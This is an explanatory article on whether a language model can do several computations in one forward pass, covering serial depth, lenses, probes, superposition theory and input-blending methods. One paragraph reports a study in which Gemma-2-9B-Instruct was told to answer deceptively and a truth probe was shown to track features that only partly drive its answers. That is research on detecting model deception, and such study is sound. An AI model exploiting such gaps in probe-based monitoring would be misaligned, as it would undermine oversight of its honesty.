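# Can One Forward Pass of a Language Model Answer Several Questions at Once?

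## What would it mean to answer several questions in one forward pass?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. For each new token, the model runs its input once through a fixed stack of layers and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This run is called a forward pass. Most current language models use the transformer design, introduced in 2017.

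Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Each token of that reasoning takes one forward pass to generate, and people can read the resulting text. The work inside a single pass leaves no text, so it matters how much a model can do in one pass and whether it can work on several things at once. Researchers use "superposition" for at least five versions of that idea, and it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about another.

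Suppose the prompt is "The atomic number of neon plus the number of legs on a spider is". Neon's atomic number is 10 and a spider has 8 legs, so the right continuation is 18. The two facts are unrelated, and few people are likely to have written down their sum, so a model that answers 18 without writing out any steps has probably found both facts and added them within one forward pass.

### From a prompt to a next token

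GPT-2 is a small public model from OpenAI. Its largest version, described in the blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), has 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. If each word of the example is one token, the prompt has 14 tokens. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers, and adds information about the token's position in the text. The 48 layers then change these vectors step by step. At the end, the model multiplies the last token's vector by its vocabulary table to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

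Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between token positions. At the position of "is", each of several attention heads weighs the positions so far and adds in a mixture of information from them. The second, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), applies the same transformation to every position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, reports that attention mainly routes and combines information, while MLPs often retrieve facts. So one plausible route to 18 is that MLPs produce a representation of 10 at "neon" and one of 8 at "spider", attention moves both to "is", and later layers add them.

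Attention and the MLP each add to the vector rather than overwrite it, and the running total at a position is called the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, hₗ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + … + (aₗ + mₗ), where h₀ is the starting vector and aₖ and mₖ are what attention and the MLP add in layer k. Because the stream is a sum, the contributions for 10 and 8 can be in the same vector at the same time.

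### Width and serial depth

The two lookups do not depend on each other, so the same layers can do both. The addition needs both results, so it has to come afterwards. Finding which element has that atomic number (argon) would take another step after the addition. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. A pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits its serial depth. Looking up a third or fourth unrelated fact hardly lengthens the chain, but it takes up more width, meaning more of the numbers in the vector, more attention heads, and more MLP units.

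Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure a network's serial depth by breaking it into operations on at most two numbers each and counting the operations on the longest path. A toy network with one input, one output and two hidden layers of four units has a depth of 9. By the same rule, doubling both hidden layers to eight units quadruples the multiplications between them but raises the depth only to 11, because adding eight numbers in pairs takes three rounds and adding four takes two. Giving the original network a third hidden layer of four units would add less computation than doubling the layers but raise the depth to 13.

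Real transformers follow the same pattern. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gives an approximate formula in which depth scales with the number of layers but only with the logarithm of the vectors' width. It also reports that depth has grown slowly in openly available models in recent years. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that in a standard transformer, a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it out as a token, which then enters the first layer of the next pass.

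So far this has only been about capacity. A wide network could look up the facts about neon and the spider in parallel, but we would need experiments to tell whether a particular model has learned to do so.

### One position or many

"One forward pass" can also mean two very different amounts of work. When a model receives a prompt, a single pass processes every position, all 14 in the example. The model then generates text in further passes, one after another, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes. Each of these passes processes one new position, using stored results from the earlier ones. Information flows only forward through the text, so the vector at "neon" cannot depend on "spider", though the vector at "is" can depend on both.

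If the model retrieves 10 at the position of "neon" and 8 at the position of "spider", the pass has done two lookups in parallel. This is not very surprising, because the architecture gives each position its own vector and its own run through the layers. A much stronger claim is that the single vector at "is" went through two lookups at once. If the model outputs "10 and 8", that doesn't settle whether one pass answered both questions, because the 8 came out of a later pass than the 10.

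### Looking inside the pass

The correct answer 18 doesn't show how the model reached it, so researchers examine the vectors the model computes between input and output. The simplest tool is nostalgebraist's logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to a vector from a middle layer, as if the model had stopped there. When applied to GPT-2 on the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" as the likelier ending in early layers and the correct "oregressive" in later ones. On the neon prompt, one would check whether 10 and 8 rise in the ranking at the word "is" in earlier layers than 18 does.

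The logit lens misses things. In another of nostalgebraist's tests, GPT-2 correctly repeated the word "plasma" from earlier in the text, yet the word ranked low until the very last layers. Either attention retrieved it late or the vector held it in a form that the lens could not decode. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) found that the logit lens gives implausible readings on some other models, such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and added a learned correction for each layer. This tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, and Barez and colleagues report that it skips over intermediate steps even more than the logit lens does. Those steps are what we want to see in the example. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, instead estimates which tokens a vector will tend to make more likely in the output at its own and later positions.

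A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the vectors. One could run thousands of prompts about different elements, collect the vectors at "is", and train a probe to predict the atomic number. High accuracy would mean that the number is decodable, that is, recoverable from the vector. But a powerful probe could also score well if the vector held only the word "neon", by learning for itself that neon goes with 10. Barez and colleagues therefore advise using simple probes and a control run with random labels, which measures how much the probe can learn on its own. Testing the probe on elements absent from its training data would be a further safeguard.

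Even when a probe cleanly recovers information from a vector, the model may not use that information. The vector can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, or information that merely correlates with what later layers do use. *What do your logits know?* (2026) distinguishes the availability of information from its causal use, and notes that the residual stream holds much information that never shows up in the next-token prediction. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), researchers asked models which of two things causes the other, then compared a linear probe's output with the model's yes-or-no answer from the same forward pass. The probe could recover the causal direction in cases where the model's answer failed to express it. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in LLaMA-2 models, which reliably recalled the intermediate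 fact in a two-step question but often failed to apply it.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features a probe uses to read truth from a model's vectors with the features that drive the model's answer. They told Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging factual statements true or false, and applied an existing truth probe. With a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few features from a large stock, they listed the features that the probe weights most and the features to which the model's answer is most sensitive. The top 100 of each list had only 12 in common. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When the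 researchers chose features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap shrank to 12% for the shared features against 8.5% for the probe-only ones. The probe-only features therefore have some effect on the answer, but they are still a poor guide to what drives it.

To learn what the model uses, researchers have to change its internal state. In activation patching, they replace part of that state with the corresponding part from another run and see how the output changes. For example, they could replace the vector at "spider", somewhere in the middle layers, with the vector at "ant" from a prompt about an ant's legs. If the answer drops from 18 to 16, that vector matters, but it might carry only the word "ant", leaving later layers to look up the number of legs. A more specific test would use a vector from a different question with the same answer as the ant question, such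 as the number of sides on a hexagon. If the sum again becomes 16, the vector carried the number itself and the later layers used it.

Failed interventions are harder to interpret, because a model often has several routes to the same answer. Blocking one may change nothing even if the model normally relies on it. Even when an intervention succeeds, the mechanism it identifies typically explains only 60–80% of the behaviour, according to Barez and colleagues.

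### Five claims under one word

Feature superposition is the oldest of the five in this literature and the furthest from answering questions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a small network can store five features as overlapping directions in a vector of two numbers, if few of them are active at once. In the example, the vector at "spider" might hold "animal", "eight", "noun" and many other features. Showing that it holds them in superposition requires finding more distinct features than the vector has dimensions. This would be evidence only about storage, since it could be true of a model that could not answer either question.

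The experimenter creates a superposed input, for example by averaging the starting vectors of "neon" and "carbon", whose atomic number is 6, and feeding in the result in place of a single word's vector. To show that the model processes both elements, one must be able to recover both answers, 18 and 14, from that one run. A model that processes only one element and discards the other would fail this test. A model with ample capacity might also fail because, as Sheffield and colleagues observe, a sum of token embeddings never appears in pretraining and has no clear counterpart in language.

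Task superposition is defined by the model's output probabilities. Suppose a prompt gives some worked examples of adding two numbers and others of multiplying them, then ends with 10 and 8. The model meets the definition if it gives substantial probability to both 18 and 80. The probability must fall on the correct answer to each task. Probability spread over 17, 18 and 19 suggests that the model is only adding and is unsure of the sum. Even when the model meets the definition, it emits only one token, so a reader of the text would see only one task's answer.

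In candidate superposition, a model's internal state represents several possible answers to a single question before the model outputs one. For example, the middle layers might represent both 18 and 20, with later layers favoring 18. A second-placed token in the logit lens isn't enough to show this, because the lens ranks the whole vocabulary and some token always comes second. Averages over many prompts also mislead. If half the runs represent only 18 and half only 20, the average looks like a mixture that no single run contained. The evidence has to come from one vector in one run, and an intervention should then show that both candidates affect the output, for instance that suppressing 18 makes the model answer 20.

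None of these four amounts to answering several independent questions, which is what most people would take the title phrase to mean. A two-question test of that claim would vary the element and the animal separately over many prompts and check that the sum follows both. Legs are a weak choice for a serious test, because most animals have none, two, four, six or eight and a guess will often be right. The test also needs baselines for each question alone and for the arithmetic. If a model gets each question right 90% of the time when asked alone, both lookups should succeed about 81% of the time, assuming that they don't interfere with each other and that their errors are unrelated. Asking "10 plus 8 is" shows how many of the remaining failures come from the arithmetic.

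A model that passes the test has answered two questions in one forward pass over the prompt. The hexagon swap can help show where in the prompt it did so. If the number 8 is already present at "spider", the model did the two lookups at different positions. To show that both lookups happened in one vector, we would need a prompt in which neither question is complete until the last token.

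## How can one vector carry several computations without mixing them up?

If a model uses one vector to look up both neon's atomic number and the number of legs on a spider, both lookups share the same few thousand numbers at every layer, and the architecture doesn't reserve any of them for either lookup. The results can still stay separate because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. This works well for storing features and less well for computing with them, and in both cases only a few features can be active at once.

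### Storing features that overlap

Researchers usually model a feature, such as "animal" or "eight", as a direction, a vector of length 1 that the network adds to the residual stream when the feature is present. To check for the feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with that direction, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. If all the directions were perpendicular, the result would be exactly 1 for a present feature and 0 for an absent one. But a 4,096-dimensional stream can contain at most 4,096 perpendicular directions.

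Many more directions can be nearly perpendicular to each other than exactly perpendicular. The squared dot product of two random unit vectors in m dimensions averages 1/m, so in 4,096 dimensions the dot product is typically about 1/64, or 0.016, in size. Each active feature therefore shifts the reading of every other feature by about 0.016, an effect called interference. These shifts have random signs and partly cancel, so k active features produce noise of about √k/64, which is 0.05 for 10 features and 0.5 for 1,000.

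Suppose a layer treats any reading above 0.5 as "present". With 10 active features, the noise would have to be ten times its usual size to cause a mistake. With 1,000 active features, roughly one absent feature in six would look present. If the network stores 100,000 features in all, about 15,000 absent features would look present, alongside the 1,000 that are. The number of features stored matters far less than the number active, because the number of directions that fit within any fixed amount of overlap grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

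Random signs are a fairly favorable case. If all the overlaps had the same sign, 32 active features would be enough to push a reading to 0.5. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, reports that a single linear readout that works for every combination of k active features needs a width that grows nearly as k². A decoder that searches for the smallest set of features that could explain the vector can work with a width of about k·log(N/k), where N is the number of features. A transformer layer begins by multiplying its input by a fixed matrix, so the width it needs is probably closer to k².

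The layer's nonlinear step, often a ReLU, can remove some of the noise. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In an extreme case, Shi and colleagues store two features in a single number h, the first as +1 and the second as −1. ReLU(h) then recovers the first and ReLU(−h) the second, unless both are present, in which case they cancel and h is zero, just as it is when neither is present. Three directions at 120° in a plane behave similarly. A ReLU readout recovers any one of them exactly if it appears alone, but all three at equal strength add up to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that from none being present.

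It is harder to say how much of this happens in real language models. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) cites work that extracted about 12 million features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers who found them thought the full number was probably orders of magnitude higher. But such features are found with sparse autoencoders, and according to Shi and colleagues, autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting point score almost as well on several standard tests as ordinary ones. The survey also describes more indirect evidence. If interference drives a model's errors, its loss should fall roughly in proportion to 1/width, and a fit to openly available language models gave an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. This result is consistent with the theory but doesn't rule out other causes.

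### Why computing takes more than storage

Answering a question means producing a new feature, for instance "10" from "neon" and "atomic number". The simplest case is a logical AND, a feature that is present only if two others both are. No linear map can compute an AND, but a single ReLU neuron can. If a and b are each 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. With one neuron per AND, a layer with n neurons computes n of them. Computation in superposition means computing more such functions than the layer has neurons.

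Elhage and colleagues gave an early example by training a network to compute the absolute value of each input. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the obvious circuit uses two neurons per input. When inputs were sparse, meaning few were nonzero at once, the network shared neurons among inputs. Shi and colleagues describe one way it corrects the resulting errors. Where a shared neuron wrongly excites an unrelated output, another neuron pushes that output below zero, and a final ReLU sets it to zero.

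Sharing neurons between functions makes interference worse. In the 4,096-dimensional example, with 10 features active, a neuron that reads one feature picks up noise of about 0.05. A neuron that serves many functions has to read many features. If its weights are the sum of 100 feature directions, the noise rises to √(100 × 10)/64, or about 0.5, the same as with 1,000 features active in the storage case. Any remaining error also enters the next layer, where it can grow.

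Even without noise, the number of weights limits how many features a network can compute. Adler and Shavit consider a network that must be able to compute any given list of N ANDs when its weights are set appropriately. There are at least N! such lists (counting the orderings alone), so the weights must hold on the order of N·log N bits to specify one. A network with a few layers of n neurons has on the order of n² weights. With a fixed number of bits per weight, it can therefore compute at most about n²/log n features, although it could store exponentially many. Shi and colleagues point out that this limit applies to an architecture that must be able to implement every list, and that a single function with a regular pattern can need fewer weights.

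### Many ANDs from few neurons

The AND of every possible pair of features is one of those regular functions. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how to compute them all with far fewer neurons than pairs.

Suppose each of 10,000 neurons reads a random tenth of the features, with weight 1 on each and a bias of −1. A neuron's output is then the number of active features in its subset minus one, or zero if that is negative, so it is positive only when at least two of those features are active. About 100 of the neurons read both "neon" and "atomic number". Averaging their outputs indicates whether both features are present.

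If only these two features are active, all 100 neurons output 1 and the average is 1. If only "neon" is active, all 100 output 0. Other active features cause errors. Suppose "neon" and "spider" are active but "atomic number" is not. About 10 of the 100 neurons also happen to read "spider", and each of these outputs 1, so the average is 0.1 instead of 0. With "neon" and five unrelated features active, the average reaches about 0.5 and the test becomes useless. So 10,000 neurons can compute half a million ANDs, but only while few features are active, and even then some pairs will by chance have larger errors than these.

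In this example, each input feature has its own separate input to the layer. If the features are in superposition instead, the neurons receive them with the interference described above, so the layer has to be wider. The following table gives the bounds that Shi and colleagues collect for a fixed number of active features and a fixed error.

| What the network must do | Width, up to constants | Source |
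|---|---|---|
| Store N features | log N | Adler and Shavit |
| Compute all pairwise ANDs of N features, each with its own input line | log⁸ N is enough | Shi and colleagues, on Hänni and colleagues |
| Compute the same ANDs from inputs in superposition | √N times powers of log N is enough | Hänni and colleagues |
| Compute any chosen list of N ANDs, with inputs and outputs in superposition | at least √(N log N); √N·log N is enough | Adler and Shavit |

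The formulas describe growth and don't give practical sizes. For a million features, Shi and colleagues note that log⁸ N is about 25 billion, far wider than any real layer. The small example above does much better than the formulas suggest because it allows larger errors and only a few active features.

Adler and Shavit's construction also needs a larger network when more features are active at once. For v active features, the network size includes a factor of v·2ᵛ, which is 8 for two active features and 10,240 for ten. They don't prove that this factor is necessary, so a better construction might avoid it. Their construction is exact, and its layers can follow one another without accumulating error. Hänni and colleagues instead add a layer that reduces errors after every layer that computes. According to their proof sketch, a network of width d can then imitate a sparse logical circuit of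 width around d^1.5.

They also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND readable by a linear probe. So finding an AND with a probe is not evidence that training produced it.

### Packing whole circuits into one network

Answering a question takes much more than a single AND, since it involves several steps and probably many neurons. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) extended the idea from logic gates to arbitrary small networks. They pack T small networks, each with n parameters, into one large network that can run any of them, provided that a single forward pass runs only k of them, with k far below T.

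In their construction, each small network gets its own random set of directions in the residual stream. The large network stores copies of each small network's neurons across several of its own neurons, each of which holds copies for many small networks. The next layer recovers a small network's neuron value by averaging over its copies. If few other networks are active, most copies have the right value, so the average is close to it. They estimated that the large network needs about k·T·n parameters, which means capacity would grow with the number of weights, rather than only with the number of neurons as it would if every small network had its own neurons.

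According to a note added to *Circuits in Superposition* in August 2025, some of its mathematics was wrong, but its broad conclusions survive. The mistake concerned how errors build up over several layers. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) found that the original design lets these errors grow too fast, and replaced it. In the new version, the large network has D neurons per layer and each small network, called a circuit, has d. Each circuit neuron still has several copies in the large network, but two circuits share at most one neuron in any set of copies. The assignment of circuits to neurons also changes from layer to layer, so that the same circuits don't keep interfering with each other.

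Most of the remaining error takes a detour. Signals from the active circuits leak into inactive ones through shared neurons, and in the next layer part of this comes back to the active circuits as noise. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Linsefors and Bushnaq obtain

- maximum number of circuits: T ≈ D²/(k²d²)
- typical error in an active circuit at layer l, from the second layer on: √((l − 1)·k·T·d²/D²)

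With D = 4,096 and d = 16, 256 circuits would fit if each had its own neurons. With superposition, the first formula gives about 4,096 circuits if 4 are active at a time, 1,024 if 8 are, and 256 if 16 are, so there is no gain left at 16. In general, the advantage disappears once the number of active circuits, k, reaches about √(D/d).

The second formula gives a less favorable result. With 1,024 circuits and 4 active, the typical error is about 0.25 at layer 2, 0.5 at layer 5 and 1 at layer 17, where it is as large as the signal. This assumes the circuits don't correct errors along the way.

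The result also requires inactive circuits to stay exactly at zero when a little noise reaches them. If they responded to the noise, the error would grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer, doubling at each layer in this example. *Rotations in Superposition* (2025) describes a version with hand-written weights, in which each circuit has an "on" indicator copied across several pairs of neurons to resist noise. The rule against sharing more than one neuron limits the number of copies. These constructions all use MLPs without attention. Bushnaq and Mendel expected theirs to extend to transformers, and a separate construction uses a seven-layer transformer to run several tasks from one prompt.

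### Does training find such solutions?

The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show whether training finds them. The conclusion on that question from the best-known test case has changed twice.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. A network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest has an average loss of 0.0833 per input. Their network had a lower loss, so it appeared to compute more functions than it had neurons. They called this compressed computation, but suspected it might differ from computation in superposition because it seemed to depend less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

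*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traces the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The network represented its 100 inputs as random, slightly overlapping directions in a residual stream, and a direct connection carried that stream to the output. Every output therefore contained small amounts of the other inputs, so the task unintentionally included correcting this mixing. The network was learning ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M describes the mixing, and it could lower its loss by fitting Mx.

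When they removed M, the network no longer beat 0.0833 on sparse inputs. A network trained with M immediately returned to 0.0833 when training continued without it. Within limits, a larger M gave a lower loss. Shi and colleagues note that these results come from single runs without error bars, and Bhagat and colleagues did not fully work out the trained network's mechanism. Still, because the advantage disappears without M, it can't have come from computing 100 clean ReLUs.

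The second reversal came in July 2026, when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the direct connection and changed how training scores errors. The usual L2 loss averages the squares of the errors, while L4 loss averages their fourth powers, which gives large errors much more weight. Suppose a network can get one output right and the other wrong by 0.8, or both wrong by 0.6. The first option has the lower sum of squares (0.64 against 0.72), but the second has the lower sum of fourth powers (0.26 against 0.41). L4 loss therefore favours moderate errors on every output over large errors on a few.

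Under L2 loss, their network learned half of the 100 functions and ignored the rest. Under L4 loss, it learned all of them about equally well, and exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave the same kind of solution. In this solution, each input activates a code of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 inputs. The researchers tested whether the choice of neurons identifies the input by taking the activation values that one input produces and placing them on another input's neurons. In every pair they tried, the largest output was the second input's, which indicates that it does. A simplified network with the same codes and only three adjustable numbers had 1.13 times the trained network's loss, while a network that handles only half of the inputs had about 28 times the trained network's loss.

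This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, and the mechanism resembles the random subsets that Hänni and colleagues describe. But active inputs leak into the outputs of inactive ones, so the network shrinks all its outputs. Shi and colleagues report an average slope of about 0.81 instead of the correct 1, even though only two of the 100 inputs were active on average. The researchers say in their post on the result that the idea of changing the loss came from Bushnaq, who co-wrote the original paper. Heimersheim co-wrote all three papers, so the group is largely correcting its own work.

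The solution varies with the task. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network on the all-pairs AND problem and found a dense circuit. For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four classes by how they respond to the two, and a weighted sum of the classes approximates the AND. This differs considerably from using small random subsets of neurons. Depth may explain some of the difference. In a one-layer network, noise can't disturb later layers, so training doesn't push the network to suppress it. In preliminary experiments that Linsefors reports in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, one-layer networks also connected circuits to neurons densely, but adding noise to the inputs to imitate a deeper network made the connections sparse.

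Language models train on cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they assign to the correct token, rather than on L2 or L4 loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim don't test cross-entropy, so their result doesn't show whether a language model would behave like a network trained on L2 loss or one trained on L4 loss.

### How many questions could one vector serve?

In these formulas, k is the number of circuits active at one position, and a question may need several. If answering a question takes five circuits (to recognize the element, find its number, and so on), then four questions make k = 20, which is past the break-even point in the example above. The limit applies to each position separately, so questions that are complete at different words interfere less with each other.

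The limit on k comes from noise that grows with each active circuit, rather than from a fixed number of slots. In a finished network T, D and d don't change, so the typical error grows with √k and the worst-case error roughly in proportion to k. Going from one active circuit to nine triples the typical error and multiplies the worst-case error by about nine. Once the noise is large enough to activate circuits that should be inactive, errors compound from layer to layer. If real models work like this, their accuracy should fall slowly and then quickly as questions are added.

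Two similar questions could be harder to combine than two different ones, because the construction gives each circuit only one place for its input. If one circuit looks up the number of legs for any animal, then asking about a spider and an ant in the same vector would feed it both animals at once. The neon and spider questions could avoid this by using separate circuits. For two similar questions, a model could use a second copy of the circuit or do the two lookups at different positions.

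All of this assumes that large models resemble the toy ones, which is far from certain. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers only yes-or-no features, that real features may not lie along simple directions, and that it is unknown whether even a significant fraction of them are sparse. Bushnaq and Mendel likewise caution that the structure of real data may not favor sparse circuits.

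The evidence from actual language models is limited. Small changes to GPT-2's internal vectors often have little effect on its output, which Hänni and colleagues cite as weak evidence of error correction. But about 20% of GPT-2's MLP neurons are active at a time, many more than the design in *Circuits in Superposition 2* implies. Linsefors and Bushnaq reply that a network could suppress noise with combinations of active neurons, and they are more confident that each circuit uses only a small share of the neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reproduces an earlier analysis of a model's circuits using individual neurons, which is consistent with that prediction. But a circuit can be sparse without sharing its neurons with others, and a model would need that sharing to fit more circuits than it could if each had its own neurons. Estimating the number of questions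 from D²/(k²d²) would also require T, d and k for a particular language model, and none of these works measures them.

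## Can a model process two inputs blended into one?

If one vector can hold several computations, blending two inputs could save work. Their average is no larger than either input, so processing it takes about as much compute as processing one. The difficulty is getting two answers out and matching each to its input. A plain average of "neon" and "carbon" is the same whichever prompt each word came from, so even a network that found both atomic numbers, 10 and 6, would have no way to match them to the prompts.

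### Networks trained on blended inputs

*DataMUX* (Murahari, Jimenez and colleagues, 2022) solved this by tagging the inputs. The network multiplies every token vector in a sentence, entry by entry, by a fixed vector of random numbers, using a different random vector for each sentence. It then averages the sentences position by position, so the third vector of the blend combines the third tokens of all the sentences. A 12-layer transformer processes the blend like a single sentence. A small additional network takes the blended output and a marker for one of the sentences, and produces a vector for that sentence alone, which a classifier turns into an answer.

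When the researchers trained this network directly on classification tasks, it failed to learn, probably because the training signals from the different sentences got mixed up. They therefore trained it first on a simpler task, naming the original token at each position of a randomly chosen sentence. It learned to do this almost perfectly with up to 20 sentences. So the network can recover 20 tagged tokens from a vector of 768 numbers. But this task tests storage, since copying a token requires almost no computation.

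Classification is more demanding, and blending 40 sentences lowered accuracy on a sentiment test by about 2 percentage points. The loss was larger on a harder test of whether one sentence follows from another, but the paper's figures for it are inconsistent. The abstract puts the loss at 40 inputs below 4 points, while the results section gives 10–15%. With 40 inputs, accuracy on this test also varied by about 10 points depending on which tag an input received. The network was 18 times as fast as an ordinary one, rather than 40 times, because the markers lengthen the sequence.

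Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2023), in *MIMONets*, used a similar scheme in which it is easier to see how the inputs come apart again. Each input gets a key, a random vector that in their transformer consists only of +1s and −1s. For inputs x and y with keys a and b, the blend is

s = a⊙x + b⊙y,

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Multiplying by a again gives a⊙s = x + (a⊙b)⊙y, because each entry of a times itself is 1. This is the original x plus a copy of y with randomly flipped signs, which is nearly perpendicular to x and acts as noise.

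But the network has to process s before separating it, and nonlinear steps such as ReLU make x and y interfere. In the image version of their network, Menet and colleagues reduce this interference by training the layers to keep the dot products between vectors roughly unchanged, so that nearly perpendicular inputs remain so. They also use an activation function that can become more linear during training. This also reduces interference, but a nearly linear layer can compute less.

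The table shows their accuracy in percent as the number of blended inputs rises. The transformer rows show averages over five tests with long inputs, on which guessing would score about 34%.

| Network | One input | Two inputs | Four inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images in 10 categories | 97.5 | 96.9 | 95.6 |
| Images in 100 categories | 83.2 | 82.3 | 78.4 |
| Transformer, blending in attention only | 60.9 | 59.9 | 56.4 |
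| Transformer, blending in attention and MLP | 60.9 | 57.1 | 47.8 |

The image network blends the pictures after its first layer and keeps them blended until the end. Processing four pictures at a time takes a quarter of the computation per picture. The transformer in the table has a single, very wide layer, so the inputs only have to stay blended through one layer. Deeper versions, which separate the inputs after each layer and blend them again for the next, lost more accuracy.

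### Why attention is the hard part

In standard attention, a single number determines how much one position reads from another. If two sentences share the same vectors, that number is the sum of the scores each sentence would have had alone. Suppose one position should read from position 2 for sentence A and from position 4 for sentence B. The summed scores are high for both, so each sentence gets about half of its information from the wrong position, which Menet and colleagues call blurring.

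Murahari and colleagues' network evidently didn't avoid the problem by reserving each attention head for one sentence, a strategy they point out is possible. It performed about as well when they cut the number of heads per layer from 12 to 2, even with many more sentences than heads.

Menet and colleagues compared the systems on two artificial tasks that require reading from the right position. In one, the network sees a list of pairs and has to recall the partner of a given item. In the other, it has to repeat whatever followed a particular token earlier in the sequence. An ordinary transformer, given one input at a time, scored 98% and 100%. With two inputs blended, DataMUX scored 20% and 6%, while their own network scored 97% and 99%. Their network uses a different form of attention that keeps most of the information from other inputs in separate directions, where the keys can remove it.

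They also argue that none of the language tasks in the DataMUX paper requires attention. If they are right, the result with 40 sentences has little bearing on questions like the one about neon and the spider, where the model has to use attention to retrieve facts from particular words.

Later work mostly tried to make the approach practical. In *MUX-PLMs* (2023), Murahari, Deshpande and colleagues built the blending into the pretraining of language models. In *RevMUX* (2024), Xu, Guo and colleagues left a trained model unchanged and trained small networks around it, testing the method with BERT, T5 and LLaMA3-8B. In RevMUX, each input first goes through some early layers alone. To blend two inputs, an added network compresses each to half the usual width, mixes a little of each into the other, and places the halves side by side in one vector for the remaining layers. This is closer to dividing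 the vector between the inputs than to adding them together. Xu and colleagues chose this design because a fixed language model has trouble telling blended inputs apart. *Semantic Multiplexing* (2025) applied blending to data transmission, with an image network whose accuracy fell from 97.0% with two tasks to 93.1% with eight.

DataMUX and RevMUX classify their inputs rather than write text, and both had to be trained to separate the answers. Ordinary language models have had no such training.

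### Blending several drafts of one text

In *Superposed Decoding*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2024) nevertheless got useful results from feeding blended inputs to Llama-2-7B without changing its weights. They wanted to offer a writer several ways to continue a sentence, using roughly the compute needed for one. With three drafts, the method works as follows.

1. The model reads the prompt normally, and its three likeliest next tokens start the three drafts.
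2. The program averages the vectors of the drafts' latest tokens, weighted by how probable each draft is, and feeds the model this average as its next input.
3. The model returns a single set of probabilities for all three drafts. The program adjusts these for each draft with an n-gram model, a table of how often each token follows the preceding one to five tokens in a large body of text.
4. Combining three drafts with three next tokens gives nine candidates. The program keeps the three most probable and returns to step 2.

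For a prompt about the fate of the Titanic, the drafts included "was sealed when it struck an iceberg" and "was sealed when it hit an iceberg". The researchers measured quality by perplexity, which is lower (better) when the text is more predictable to a larger model. The three drafts averaged 5.0, 8.0 and 10.1, compared with 5.2 for a single text sampled in the usual way. Text from the n-gram model alone scored 153, so the drafts' quality clearly came mostly from the language model. Producing three drafts together was 2.44 times as fast as producing them separately.

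Drafts are much easier to blend than unrelated questions, because they share a prompt that the model has read normally. The blend affects only the few tokens that follow, which are often nearly interchangeable. After either "struck" or "hit", the next word is probably "an", so one prediction works for both drafts. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the drafts usually differ in form rather than meaning.

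Suppose instead that the question was about neon in one draft of the earlier example and carbon in another. The model would have to give high probability to both 18 and 14, and the n-gram model would have to match each number to its draft. But both drafts end with the same five words, "legs on a spider is", so an n-gram model that looks back five tokens couldn't distinguish them.

The researchers also tested whether the model's response to a blend resembles the same blend of its responses to the separate tokens. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity averaged at least 0.6 over the first ten tokens, after which the method drifted away from the separate drafts. The match is loose, since 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 53°. If one draft is much more likely than the others, its token dominates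 both sides of the comparison, so the two sides would agree even if the other drafts had no effect on the model's response.

### Pretraining on averaged tokens

In *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition*, Peng, Gigant and Quesnelle (2026) gave models blended inputs during the first part of pretraining. They split the text into groups of consecutive tokens (16, for example), averaged each group into one vector, and trained the model to predict the tokens in the next group. The training target gave all the tokens in that group equal probability, regardless of their order. Training then continued as usual, one token at a time. Shao and colleagues had earlier proposed nearly the same procedure, called patch-level training.

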